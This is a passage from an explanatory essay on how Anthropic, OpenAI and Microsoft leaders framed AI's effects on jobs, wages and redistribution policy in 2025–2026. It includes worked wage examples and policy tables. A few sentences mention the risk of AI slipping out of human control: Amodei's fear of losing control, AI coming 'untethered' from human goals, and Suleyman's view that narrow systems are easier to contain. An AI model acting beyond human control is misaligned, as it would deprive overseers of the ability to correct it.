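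The last reason is that developers can find and fill the gaps in what AI does. If a machine makes widgets and loading it by hand takes 1 per cent of the effort, workers who only load machines can produce a hundred times as many widgets. AI companies, however, measure where each model fails, collect examples of the failed task and train the next model on them. Image generators used to draw hands with the wrong number of fingers, and developers fixed that quickly. The practice workplaces that Mechanize built serve the same purpose. In the tax office, the tenth of the work still left to the clerk would be used to train AI the following year.

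Training can make the software better at tax, but it does not provide a named person to take responsibility for the return, which a customer may want, or a licence, which the law may require.

Amodei agrees that some large companies will adopt AI slowly, but says startups could help them adopt it faster or take their customers. People could move into physical work, but he says machines already do much of it and powerful AI could speed up the design of robots. He thinks slow adoption and physical work would both delay the effects on jobs, but doubts the delay would be long.

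### An hour's work for fifty cents

Comparative advantage was part of Amodei's case for optimism in 2024, but in 2026 he listed it among the objections he had to answer. He argues that if AI systems are thousands of times more productive than people, even tiny costs of dealing with a person could outweigh the benefit, and human wages might be very low in any case.

Suppose a clerk earns $60,000 a year, or about $30 an hour, and AI can do an hour of her work for $0.50. If employers can buy as many of those hours as they want, none of them needs to pay her more than $0.50 an hour for the same work. Her employer might still give her the disputes, but only if she charged no more than the AI costs. At $0.50 an hour for 2,000 hours a year, she would earn $1,000.

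For $1,000 to buy what $60,000 used to buy, prices would have to fall by more than 98 per cent. AI might cut the price of legal advice or films that much, but rent is much less likely to fall as far because land would stay scarce. The owner also could not legally offer her the job, since the federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, so in practice the ceiling would leave her unemployed.

Dealing with the clerk also costs money. If a supervisor who earns $60 an hour spends one minute explaining a task to her, that minute costs $1, twice what an hour of her work is worth.

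AI could cause trouble even at a much higher price than that. In a footnote, Amodei imagines an AI company supplying labour at 20 per cent of what people cost. That would cap the clerk's wage at $6 an hour, which is below the minimum wage.

The ceiling on wages depends on AI hours being plentiful. If chips or electricity ran short, employers would bid up the price of an AI hour, and the most they would pay a person would rise with it. The ceiling also applies only where the employer regards the AI's work and the person's as interchangeable.

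### What people might still be paid for

The economist Daniel Susskind has asked what paid work would remain if machines could do every economically useful task more productively than people. He expects some to remain because of what he calls general equilibrium limits, preference limits and moral limits.

General equilibrium limits are the same idea as comparative advantage. Susskind largely agrees with Amodei on this point. He too warns that comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage, and in some of his own models wages fall to zero.

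Preference limits arise when customers want a person to do the work. They may value a suit because someone tailored it by hand, or enjoy watching an athlete push the limits of the human body. Chess programs have been better than the world champion since the late 1990s, yet the game has become more popular. A dying patient may want someone who can feel her distress as well as recognise it. The fifty-cent ceiling does not apply to this work because a machine cannot offer a human presence.

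Amodei doubts that the human touch will save many jobs, though he is less certain about this than about the other objections. His sister had medical problems during a pregnancy and found that Claude had a better bedside manner than the people treating her. Susskind might answer that she mainly wanted information and reassurance, which people will accept from a machine. But Susskind also thinks that tastes can change, and that much better results could weaken a preference for human service.

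Amodei's stronger point is that the human touch would have to provide work for nearly everyone. Millions of people play chess, but very few earn a living from it. In a later essay, Amodei mentions chess, Go and mountain climbing as things people still devote their lives to even though machines do them better. He uses them as evidence that life can have a purpose, but they are much weaker evidence about wages.

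Moral limits cover decisions that people think a human ought to make, such as sentencing a criminal or firing a weapon. If the law requires a person to make the decision, that person keeps the job even if a machine would be cheaper. Amodei does not address these limits in his replies on jobs, but he seems to accept some of them elsewhere. In 2024 he said he was not suggesting that AI should literally replace judges. In 2026 he worried that a handful of people could command an army of drones without needing anyone else to cooperate.

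According to Susskind, a moral limit will hold only if people believe that human judgement matters whatever the results. Someone who wants human judges because they are fairer will have to reconsider if AI judges become fairer. A country also needs far fewer judges than clerks, so such a limit would protect few jobs unless voters decide that many more decisions require a person.

Amodei's statement that "AI will be able to do everything" is a claim about what machines can do. Susskind shows that some people could still have paid work even if this is true. But he does not estimate how many people the remaining tasks could support, which is what worries Amodei.

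### Five ways to buy time

The January essay offers five defences against job losses, and Amodei says he thinks of all of them as "ways to buy time".

First, he wants better data on job displacement as it happens. Anthropic already publishes an Economic Index of how customers use Claude, but he notes that governments lack detailed, frequent figures on which firms use AI.

He next asks AI companies to steer their customers toward "innovation", which means using AI to do more with the same people, rather than "cost savings", which means doing the same work with fewer. The tax office faced this choice between starting the refund service and dismissing five clerks. Amodei admits that any competitive AI company will have to serve some customers of both kinds, so Anthropic can encourage the refund service but will still sell to an owner who wants to cut the payroll.

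Amodei also says employers should look after their own staff, first by moving them to new roles. Later, he suggests, very rich companies might keep paying people who no longer produce anything of value. This would help existing employees but not graduates whom nobody hires, who are the group his forecast is about.

The fourth defence is philanthropy. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and Amodei criticises other rich people in the technology industry for becoming cynical about giving.

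Finally, he calls for progressive taxes, perhaps aimed at AI companies in particular. John D. Rockefeller's fortune equalled about 2 per cent of America's annual output. The same share today would be $600 billion, and Elon Musk had about $700 billion when Amodei wrote. He warns billionaires that if they do not support a good tax, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob".

That threat works only while the public has power over the rich. Amodei also fears that democracy could weaken once the economy no longer needs most people's labour. If it did, billionaires would have less and less reason to worry about a mob. His argument is therefore a reason to pass the tax early, before unemployment becomes severe.

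### The proposals of June 2026

In June 2026, Amodei stated his aim more plainly in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writing that lasting job displacement is "undesirable and dangerous" and that people should do all they can to prevent it. He denied wanting to be a "prophet of doom", but he thought there was a decent chance of large, lasting job losses anyway, because AI copies human thinking so broadly.

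Anthropic (2026) published an economic policy framework alongside the essay. The framework includes the sentence "We are not seeking job displacement" and sets out different policies for three levels of American unemployment.

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all working-age adults, wage insurance, tax credits for firms that keep and redeploy staff, training grants |
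| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically, payments for people whose benefits run out, rules and incentives to slow displacement |
| Above historical peaks | Income support that can last for years, new taxes on capital, consumption or AI use, and possibly a basic income or public wealth fund |

A public wealth fund is a state-run investment fund that pays its returns to citizens. Wage insurance tops up the pay of someone who has to take a lower-paid job. If the clerk's pay fell from $60,000 a year to $40,000, the insurance could cover part of the $20,000 difference for a limited time. According to the framework, American evidence suggests wage insurance can pay for itself because people return to work sooner and pay more tax, but studies from Canada and Germany are less encouraging.

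The tax credits are meant to make it cheaper to keep a worker. In an earlier list of policy options, Anthropic relayed a complaint from Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. She argues that American firms can deduct the full cost of an AI system at once but face many restrictions when deducting the cost of training staff.

The investment accounts are a form of predistribution. According to a company summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the existing American accounts for children can hold only index funds. Anthropic wants to let them own stakes in AI companies directly. But the accounts grow slowly. At 7 per cent a year, $5,000 becomes about $7,000 in five years and $38,000 in thirty. The framework concedes that the accounts cannot make up for permanent job losses that come soon.

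The framework also acknowledges a conflict between its own proposals. Tax credits for keeping staff make sense if jobs will recover, but otherwise they tie people's income to employment when society may need to separate the two. In that case, Anthropic would expect to phase some of the credits out.

It is vaguest about the scenario with the highest unemployment, which Amodei considers the most likely in the long run. For that scenario, it lists candidate policies but says the company is "not yet ready to advocate" any of them. It promises that Anthropic will pay its "fair share" but doesn't say what that share is. Anthropic also committed $200 million to an Economic Futures Research Fund, but *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (Huamani, 2026) reports few details beyond a plan to pay for trials and evaluations of promising policies.

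In July Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market. This is compatible with Amodei's forecast, although Lichtenberg (2026) treated it as a refutation in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. Amodei had said in January that AI was probably not displacing workers yet, and his deadline is years away. But each year without a visible effect leaves less time for the forecast to come true.

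McCrory was also one of the economists who built the company's model of the years to 2030. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents modest, substantial and extreme scenarios without assigning them probabilities. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 and about a tenth of a point to unemployment. In the extreme scenario, output grows by 15 per cent a year while nearly a fifth of office workers have no job, according to Euronews' *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (2026).

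Overall unemployment reaches 11.9 per cent in the extreme scenario. American unemployment peaked at about 25 per cent in the 1930s, so even this scenario would fall in the framework's middle level. Anthropic would consider the basic income and the wealth fund only at the level above, so a country could have the fastest growth in its history and nearly a fifth of its office workers unemployed without reaching that level.

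### Building what he warns about

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) introduced Amodei as both "the architect of the most powerful and popular AI system for global business" and a man warning of damage to civilisation. The obvious objection is that he should stop building AI if he thinks it could put millions of people out of work. A more cynical objection is that the warnings are good for business. Quartz wrote that the January essay "also reads as a positioning statement". In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, the commentator saanyaojha rejects the familiar charge that Amodei stokes fear to protect his market position.

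The suspicion is reasonable, because a warning that AI could soon do the work of half of employers' junior staff also advertises the product to them. The footnote about cheap labour includes a revenue estimate. Workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, and a company that took a quarter of that market at 20 per cent of the human price would earn $3 trillion and save its customers $12 trillion. An investor could still read this as a business plan, although Amodei uses the figure to show that AI fortunes could grow large enough to damage society, and he expects cheaper labour to increase demand.

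There is some evidence against the cynical version. IT之家, citing Business Insider, reported that by June AI executives including Amodei were talking less about lost jobs and more about new opportunities because their companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. If frightening people about jobs were good for business, the executives would have had strong reason to do more of it then.

Amodei answers the main objection by arguing that stopping would achieve little. If one company does not build powerful AI, he writes, "others will do so nearly as fast", and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He calls substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable" and thinks its invention was probably inevitable once people had the transistor. Mechanize's founders make a similar argument, but Amodei concludes that democracies should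 deny China advanced chips and use the resulting lead of a few years to build AI more carefully.

The answer is persuasive about Anthropic closing down, which would probably save few jobs, but less persuasive as a justification for going at full speed. Every leading AI company could say the same about its rivals, and "nearly as fast" implies that quitting would cause some delay. Amodei values delay, since he describes all five of his defences as ways to buy time. Anthropic replies in the June framework that a firm that slows down alone loses its market to others. It therefore wants any slowdown to apply to every company.

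Later in the year Amodei became more willing to ask for a slowdown. In September he told CBS News, "We need to slow down" (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes him as saying that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to make AI systems safer. His concern there was losing control of AI, not employment, but he was now recommending something close to what he had called untenable in January.

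By December he was applying the idea to jobs. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026) reports that he said the risk to employment might limit how fast the United States deploys AI. He still opposed a pause by American companies alone. 格隆汇's *Anthropic CEO：出于就业风险考虑，AI的部署可能需要放缓* (2026) adds that he thought the industry should consider a worldwide pause in development if each side could check that the others complied.

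Slowing deployment is a smaller step than stopping development. A company could keep training better models while employers introduced them more gradually, and a clerk would lose her job only when her own office installed the software. The June framework had included government limits on the pace of displacement only for unemployment of about 10 per cent. A slowdown prompted by the risk alone would start earlier, while most of the affected workers still had jobs.

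## OpenAI: from outperforming humans at most work to not replacing them

By the end of 2026, Dario Amodei was asking for slower deployment of AI, partly to protect jobs. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had moved in the opposite direction that year. In April, OpenAI proposed policies on the scale of the New Deal to address job losses, and by June Altman was writing that the company did not want to automate everything. OpenAI had also changed how it described its purpose, though by less than the new wording suggests.

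### A goal measured in paid work

OpenAI set out its purpose in a charter in 2018, when it was a nonprofit research laboratory. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", and it defined this intelligence as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A system that wrote great poetry but could not do most paid jobs would not meet that definition. OpenAI did not explain why it chose paid work as the standard, but one reason may be that outsiders can measure wages.

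The Charter contains nothing about jobs, wages or unemployment, but in it OpenAI made two promises that affect who gains from these systems. It promised to use any influence it had over them "for the benefit of all" and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". It also promised to stop competing with any safety-minded rival that came close to succeeding first and to help it instead, typically if the rival had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

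OpenAI's 2018 Charter does not make clear whether OpenAI expected workers to keep working. Its goal of benefiting all of humanity could mean cheap medicine, a monthly payment or a better job.

### A dividend of $13,500

Altman wrote about income in a March 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*. The title refers to the tendency of computer chips to double in power for the same price about every two years. Altman (2021) thought AI could similarly make most goods cheaper, because labour makes up much of their cost and the price of many kinds of labour would "fall toward zero". He also expected power to shift from labour to capital, leaving most people worse off unless governments acted.

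He wrote that new jobs would appear, as they had after every technological revolution, but that many would not produce much economic value as people now understand it. Taxing wages would therefore raise less and less, so he proposed taxing companies and land instead.

Each year, companies above a certain size would give an American Equity Fund new shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value, and landowners would pay it 2.5 per cent of the value of their land in cash. The fund would distribute the shares and cash to every adult citizen. The sums below are based on Altman's assumptions for ten years ahead.

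| | Companies | Private land | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in 2021 | $50 trillion | $30 trillion | $80 trillion |
| Value after doubling in ten years | $100 trillion | $60 trillion | $160 trillion |
| After a 15% fall caused by the tax | $85 trillion | $51 trillion | $136 trillion |
| Yearly tax at 2.5% | $2.1 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $3.4 trillion |
| Per adult, for 250 million adults | $8,500 | $5,100 | $13,600 |

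Altman put the result at about $13,500. He assumed that companies would grow only about as fast as they had over the previous century, so the figure does not depend on an AI boom. He preferred shares to a tax on profits because companies can disguise profits or move them abroad, and because citizens who own shares want the companies to do well. Existing investors would bear the cost, since their stakes would slowly shrink. A 10 per cent stake would fall to about 7.8 per cent after ten years if its owner bought no more shares.

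A clerk who used to earn $60,000 could not live as before on $13,500, especially since most of it would be in shares that she would have to sell to pay the rent. Altman answers that prices will fall. He asks readers to imagine everything, including housing, halving in price every two years. Over ten years that would cut prices by a factor of 32, and $13,500 would buy what about $430,000 buys now. But in the same essay he also assumes that land will double in value over those ten years. His example of a cheap house is one that robots build on "land you already own", which would not help a tenant.

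The plan also has a political weakness. Altman suggested a constitutional amendment fixing the permitted range of the tax, to stop people from "consistently voting themselves more money". People who had lost their economic leverage would then be unable to vote for a higher dividend through ordinary legislation, however rich the owners of AI became.

Altman called the fund a conversation starter. In an earlier blog post, *American Equity*, he had proposed giving every adult citizen a yearly share of GDP. The 2021 version specified a tax rate, a tax base and a payment that critics could dispute, but OpenAI's own policy paper, five years later, specifies none of these.

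### Five proposals from April 2026

Altman still expected AI to advance very quickly. In March 2026 he predicted that by late 2028 there could be more cognitive capacity inside data centres than outside them, according to Fortune (2026). On 6 April OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a 13-page paper on how governments should prepare for superintelligence. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* lists the paper's ideas, eleven on the economy and nine on safety and oversight. Five of the economic ideas bear most directly on pay and jobs.

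| Proposal | Figures | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Public wealth fund | None | Left for governments and AI companies to work out |
| Taxes moved from labour to capital | No rates | Investors, companies and perhaps firms that automate |
| Shorter working week | 32 hours or four days, at full pay | Employers, out of higher productivity |
| Safety nets that expand automatically | No thresholds or benefit levels | Not stated, but presumably taxpayers |
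| A say for workers | None | Costs little |

OpenAI's public wealth fund would invest in AI companies and the wider economy on behalf of every citizen, including people who own no shares. The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* points out that OpenAI did not say where the initial money would come from. Norway and Alaska financed their own funds with revenue from natural resources. Alaska's fund pays each resident around $1,000 a year, according to Prospect.

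Altman later suggested giving the American government 5 per cent of OpenAI, according to a Financial Times report cited in Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit*. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, the stake would be worth $50 billion, or about $185 for each American adult. A 5 per cent annual return would give each adult about $9 a year. Under Altman's 2021 plan, the company would have handed over the same 5 per cent in the first two years at the full rate and continued contributing after that. The Fulcrum criticises the newer idea as a one-off sum that would run out after ten years.

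Senator Bernie Sanders cites OpenAI's proposal in support of a far more drastic one. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he quotes its clause on the fund as evidence that the industry accepts the principle. His office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that his bill would create a fund worth $7 trillion, which could initially pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. A 5 per cent stake in the same companies would pay only about a tenth as much. Even Sanders's fund would initially distribute about $350 billion a year, roughly 2 per cent of what American workers now earn.

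OpenAI's case for changing the tax base is that payroll tax revenue falls when software replaces workers. A clerk on $60,000 and her employer, for example, together pay $9,180 a year in Social Security and Medicare taxes. If the employer replaces her with software, those programmes lose all of it. The employer may pay more corporate income tax if profit rises, but that tax does not go into the Social Security fund. OpenAI therefore suggests raising more from capital gains "at the top", corporate income and lasting AI-driven returns, according to *Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess* (Angelo, 2026). The company would also explore "taxes related to automated labor".

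This would reverse decades of American policy. The top federal rate is 20 per cent on capital gains and 37 per cent on labour income, and Congress cut the corporate rate from 35 to 21 per cent in 2017, according to Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026). Fortune (2026) calls OpenAI's failure to name a new corporate rate a "diplomatic omission". Lawmakers would also have to define automated labour in order to tax it. The office's form-filling tool does part of ten people's work, and the law would have to specify whether the owner owes tax for using it or only for the clerks who leave.

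The shorter week is the only one of the five that includes a number. NDTV's *OpenAI proposes a four-day work week to share AI productivity gains* quotes OpenAI's proposal that governments encourage employers and unions to try a 32-hour week "with no loss in pay" while keeping output and service constant. If the trial worked, workers would keep the shorter week, save the time as paid leave, or combine the two. Matching the output of a 40-hour week in 32 hours requires producing 25 per cent more per hour.

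AI could easily exceed that. In the tax office, the tool doubled each clerk's output to 20 returns a day. If customers still want 500 returns a week, the office needs five clerks working five days or 6.25 clerks working four. The four-day week would save about one of the five threatened jobs. To keep all ten clerks busy, the owner would have to cut the week to two and a half days at full pay, and a competitor with five full-time clerks would have half the wage bill.

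The automatic safety net is meant to avoid waiting for Congress during a crisis. When agreed indicators crossed a threshold, unemployment benefits would become more flexible, and cash assistance and training vouchers would start. The extra help would end when conditions settled. The indicators would include unemployment and measures of displacement by region or industry, according to Research Live's *OpenAI encourages employers to convert AI efficiency gains into employee benefits*. Regional triggers could matter a lot, because if AI closed most of the offices in a city that depends on back-office work, the national unemployment rate might hardly change. The scheme's usefulness depends on its thresholds, but OpenAI did not propose any. Two months later, Anthropic attached rough levels of unemployment to its own measures.

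OpenAI also wants workers to have a formal role in how employers introduce AI, because they know best how the work gets done and could direct AI first to dangerous or repetitive tasks. OpenAI calls this "input", which is weaker than a right to refuse. The clerks might persuade the owner to use the tool for scanning first and still lose five jobs once it can do the rest. For people who lose their jobs, OpenAI proposes more paid work in childcare, elder care, education and health, where it expects human contact to remain central.

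### The charge of "regulatory nihilism"

Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". In *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, Goldman (2026) reports his argument that the proposals would require fundamental changes to society and enormous political effort, and will not happen by themselves. He argues that a company can look responsible and remain unregulated by recommending them while doing nothing to bring them about. Leicht wanted the industry to spend its lobbying money and skill on the agenda instead.

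The industry's political spending supports this suspicion about motives. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has been the largest donor to Leading the Future, a political action committee that promotes industry-friendly AI policy. The committee campaigned against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who wrote New York's RAISE Act, a law on AI safety and transparency. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thought the paper was a real improvement on OpenAI's earlier ones and liked its ideas on audits and incident reports. He hoped the company would now stop "attacking politicians pushing the very policies OpenAI is now endorsing".

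OpenAI replies that it never meant the paper as a finished programme. It called the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and asked others to challenge them or choose among them through the democratic process. Altman told Axios, "Some will be good. Some will be bad," and added that the company felt urgency. OpenAI also offered research grants of up to $100,000 each, with up to $1 million in credits for using its models, and had received more than 400 responses by 9 June.

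That is a fair defence against the complaint that the paper is vague, but not against Leicht's complaint about lobbying, because a company can invite discussion of a law while paying to defeat the law's supporters. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser on AI, said senators had already heard much of the content at forums in 2023 and 2024, so what was missing was mechanisms to carry out the ideas.

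"Nihilism" is still too strong a word. A company that wanted no regulation would have little reason to suggest higher taxes on its own profits, and Sanders has shown that opponents can use such suggestions. Axios considers many of the proposals politically impossible for now, but points out that Congress passed huge relief measures within weeks in 2020. If mass layoffs led to a similar response, politicians would probably turn to existing plans, and a plan that specified rates and thresholds would be much more useful to them.

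### From what machines do to what users do

On 26 April, less than three weeks after the policy paper, OpenAI published a statement under Altman's name setting out five principles: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) keeps the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity but leaves out the definition of AGI as outperforming people at work. It also drops the promise to help a rival that is ahead, as Desmarais points out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*.

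In 2018, OpenAI described machines that would outperform humans at economically valuable work. Now it says "users should reliably be able to accomplish increasingly valuable tasks" with its services. This will often mean augmenting workers, but empowering every user can also leave a particular worker without work. The owner of the tax office is a user too, and preparing 100 returns a day without any clerks is a valuable task. So is filling in the form at home with ChatGPT, for a customer who would otherwise go to the office.

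Altman presents broad access as the alternative to a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence. Access gives people new abilities but little leverage over the company that provides the service, which can raise the price or change the terms. Altman seems to see some of the difficulty, because he adds that governments "may need to consider new economic models" so that everyone can take part in creating value.

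That spring Altman also posted on X that OpenAI wanted to "augment and elevate" people and not build "entities to replace them", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI*. He called "jobs doomerism" probably wrong in the long term, which does not rule out a bad few years first. He wrote that people who did not want to work hard would not have to, and could still have an "amazing life of prosperity". They would need an income that did not come from hard work, so even this reassuring prediction depends on somebody building the wealth fund or an equivalent.

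### "Delighted to be wrong"

On 26 May Altman spoke by video to a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. According to Commonwealth Bank's *‘We try to think out loud’* (2026), he said OpenAI's forecasts about the technology had been "roughly right" but that it had been "pretty wrong" about the effects on society and the economy. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026) reports that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs "by now" and was "delighted to be wrong about this".

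Altman based his explanation on his own experience. Small (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a ‘Jobs Apocalypse’* that Altman had let AI answer his email and Slack messages and discovered how much he valued dealing with people. He concluded that machines cannot easily take over the "human part" of a job. That may be true of a chief executive, whose colleagues want to know what he personally thinks, but a customer who emails the tax office to ask whether a form has arrived probably doesn't care whether a person or a machine replies.

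Altman's admission is also narrower than the headlines about it, because he said he had been wrong about how much would happen by May 2026. That does not mean entry-level jobs are safe from the systems he expects by 2028. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) reports that in the same week Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a Vatican conference there was "a real possibility" that AI would displace human labour on a very large scale. Olah and Altman could both be right if the losses come later than Altman first expected.

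### What the June post rejects

On 8 June Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published *Built for broad benefit*, the company's plan for its next phase. "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want," they wrote (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They thought such a future would be unfulfilling and also dangerous, since AI might come "untethered" from people's goals.

Read literally, the sentence rules out very little. OpenAI could automate nine-tenths of paid work, or build systems that outperform people at "most" of it, without entirely automating everything. It could therefore fully meet the 2018 definition without breaking the 2026 promise. Altman and Pachocki do disagree with Mechanize's founders, but the two positions could look much the same to someone whose job is automated.

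They reserve setting direction, making trade-offs and applying judgement for people, and write that a "key long-term role" will be "deciding what is worth doing". In the tax office, that is mostly the owner's job already, and it is hard to see why an employer would pay ten clerks to do it. The clerks could share the job if they owned the business, or each could start a firm staffed by AI, which OpenAI wants to encourage.

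One of the three goals in the post is to build an automated AI researcher. The previous autumn, OpenAI had aimed to build a fully autonomous one by March 2028. Altman and Pachocki now say that by then AI may do "a significant fraction" of the company's research "in tandem" with its staff. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* treats this change as a retreat from full autonomy. Altman and Pachocki justify the goal partly on safety grounds, because they think people will need AI's help to work out how to control more capable systems. They also want an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that OpenAI rejects all regulation.

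### Why the message changed

Microsoft's leaders also began to speak differently about jobs in 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had always predicted that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed, attacked other executives for saying the opposite. In *AI's big messaging pivot*, published on Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith considers why the messaging changed.

Altman says the evidence changed his mind. This is partly plausible, because Anthropic's head of economics also saw no significant effect on American employment that summer, and a person who expected large losses by 2026 ought to revise that belief. But Amodei had access to much the same evidence and kept his forecast. The interview in Sydney also came only seven weeks after OpenAI's plans for mass displacement, and employment figures are rarely conclusive over so short a period. Altman could reply that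 he was planning for a risk in April and describing the present in May.

Smith puts more weight on politics. Earlier in the year he had described the industry's sales pitch as a promise to put people and their descendants "on welfare forever", with some chance of killing everyone. Polls showed Americans turning strongly against AI. Sanders was warning of catastrophe, the Trump administration was considering government checks on new models, and people in Washington and the industry were openly discussing nationalisation. A government is more likely to take over an industry that voters see as a threat to their jobs. Altman had by then called it "tone-deaf" for AI executives to announce that their products would take people's work, a criticism of how the forecast sounds that would apply even if the forecast were correct.

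OpenAI's commercial interests could have pushed Altman either toward or away from saying that AI will not replace workers. Smith thinks Altman may have seen a chance to offer a friendlier alternative to Anthropic, which seemed to have overtaken OpenAI in revenue and market value. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $1 trillion, which gave it a reason to avoid public hostility. But some of the investors it needed to attract hoped that AI would cut employers' wage bills, and telling them that AI will not replace anyone makes the product sound less valuable.

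The change is also smaller than it looks. Smith traces it to 2014, when Altman warned of "a new idle class", and finds that by 2024 Altman was writing that he had "no fear that we'll run out of things to do". In a 2025 essay, *Three Observations*, Altman invited readers to imagine a million junior virtual coworkers in every field of knowledge work. He seems to have believed for years that AI would take over a great many existing jobs and that people would find others. Until 2026 the public mostly heard about the jobs AI would take over. Public hostility explains the new emphasis better than new evidence does, but it does not show that Altman is insincere when he says people will find other work.

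Smith doubts some of the arguments for the new message. He accepts that AI will probably create work for a while, as earlier technologies did. For the long run, optimists increasingly rely on customers paying for human contact, but Smith has watched people pay extra for a driverless taxi to avoid talking to a driver. He still welcomes the message, because he suggests that engineers who keep hearing that AI is a tool for people may come to believe it and choose research projects that fit. At OpenAI, that influence would have to compete with the goals in the June post. The company has set a date for the automated researcher, but not for its other goals of speeding up the economy while spreading the gains and giving everyone on Earth a "personal AGI".

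## Microsoft: "humanist superintelligence" and public permission

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest financial backer, also trains its own AI models. On 6 November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its Microsoft AI division, announced a team to build superintelligence and published an essay on what kind it should be. Most of the essay is about keeping AI under human control. It has very little about jobs, which Suleyman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, discussed at more length in 2026.

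### What Suleyman wants to build

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) uses the term to mean very advanced AI that always works "in service of" people. Each system would address a particular problem, usually within one field, and would have only limited freedom to act. He rules out "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy" and does not want AI "designed to beat all humans at all tasks". OpenAI's 2018 charter came close to making such AI its goal.

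Suleyman gives three examples. Everyone who wants one would have a cheap AI companion to help them learn and get things done. Medical systems would diagnose illness at expert level anywhere in the world. AI would help scientists develop new batteries, carbon removal and perhaps fusion power. He predicts cheap and abundant renewable energy before 2040.

Suleyman wants to keep the systems narrow for safety. He writes that nobody he has met can explain how to guarantee control over a machine that keeps getting smarter than its makers, and he thinks specialised systems would be easier to contain. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Microsoft would accept some loss of capability in return, and quotes him as calling acceleration at all costs "a crazy suicide mission". He concedes that companies with fewer scruples might move faster,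 and says governments and companies would have to coordinate to prevent this.

Suleyman devotes one clause of the essay to paid work, writing that humanist superintelligence "helps support and grow human roles, not take them away". He also expects AI to "increase wealth broadly" and mentions Nadella's hope of raising world economic growth to 10 per cent a year. But he doesn't explain what would stop an employer from using the technology to cut staff, or how the wealth would reach people who don't own shares.

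Limiting an AI to one field does not protect the people who work in that field. A system that could do only tax work would be narrow, and probably easy to control, but it could still put every clerk in a tax office out of work. The clerks could look for jobs in other fields, unless companies had built narrow systems for those fields too.

Suleyman's medical example raises the same problem. He reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, solved 85 per cent of a set of very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while human doctors solved about 20 per cent at best and ordered more expensive tests. He expects doctors to welcome the "extra support". They may, though these cases are too unusual to show how the system would do in a routine appointment. But if the gap is nearly that wide, doctors will struggle to tell when the system is wrong, and hospitals may start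 to question what they are paying doctors to add. Hospitals would still have reason to keep doctors to examine patients, treat them and take responsibility, but perhaps not for diagnosis alone.

### Tasks or jobs within 18 months

In February 2026, three months after the essay, Suleyman made a forecast in a Financial Times interview that seemed to conflict with it. He predicted "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". He then mentioned lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people who sit at a computer, and said that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes both passages.

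Suleyman said "tasks" both times, but several reports presented his claim as one about jobs. TechRadar quoted him accurately but also reported that he believed AI could "replace white-collar job roles". The Decoder introduced the quotation as a prediction of the end of traditional white-collar work. Fortune (2026) concluded that in 18 months graduates of law and business schools would be "out of luck".

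The difference matters, but as in the tax office, many people can still lose their jobs if most of their tasks are automated and demand does not grow enough. Suleyman made no forecast about demand.

Suleyman also conflated what AI will be able to do with what employers will use it to do. Laboratories can test for "human-level performance", but work is "fully automated" only after somebody has bought the software, connected it to the customer files and decided who answers for mistakes. Amodei, who is hardly a sceptic about AI, expects this adoption to lag behind capability. Suleyman gave both almost the same deadline, between February and August 2027, and he could easily be right about what the models can do by then but wrong about how much office work they will have taken over.

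Suleyman's forecast does not strictly contradict his essay, because the essay sets a goal. But his division operates Copilot, one of the most widely used AI tools for office work, so if he wants AI to "grow human roles", he has more influence over that than almost anyone else who makes such predictions.

### Nadella and "social permission"

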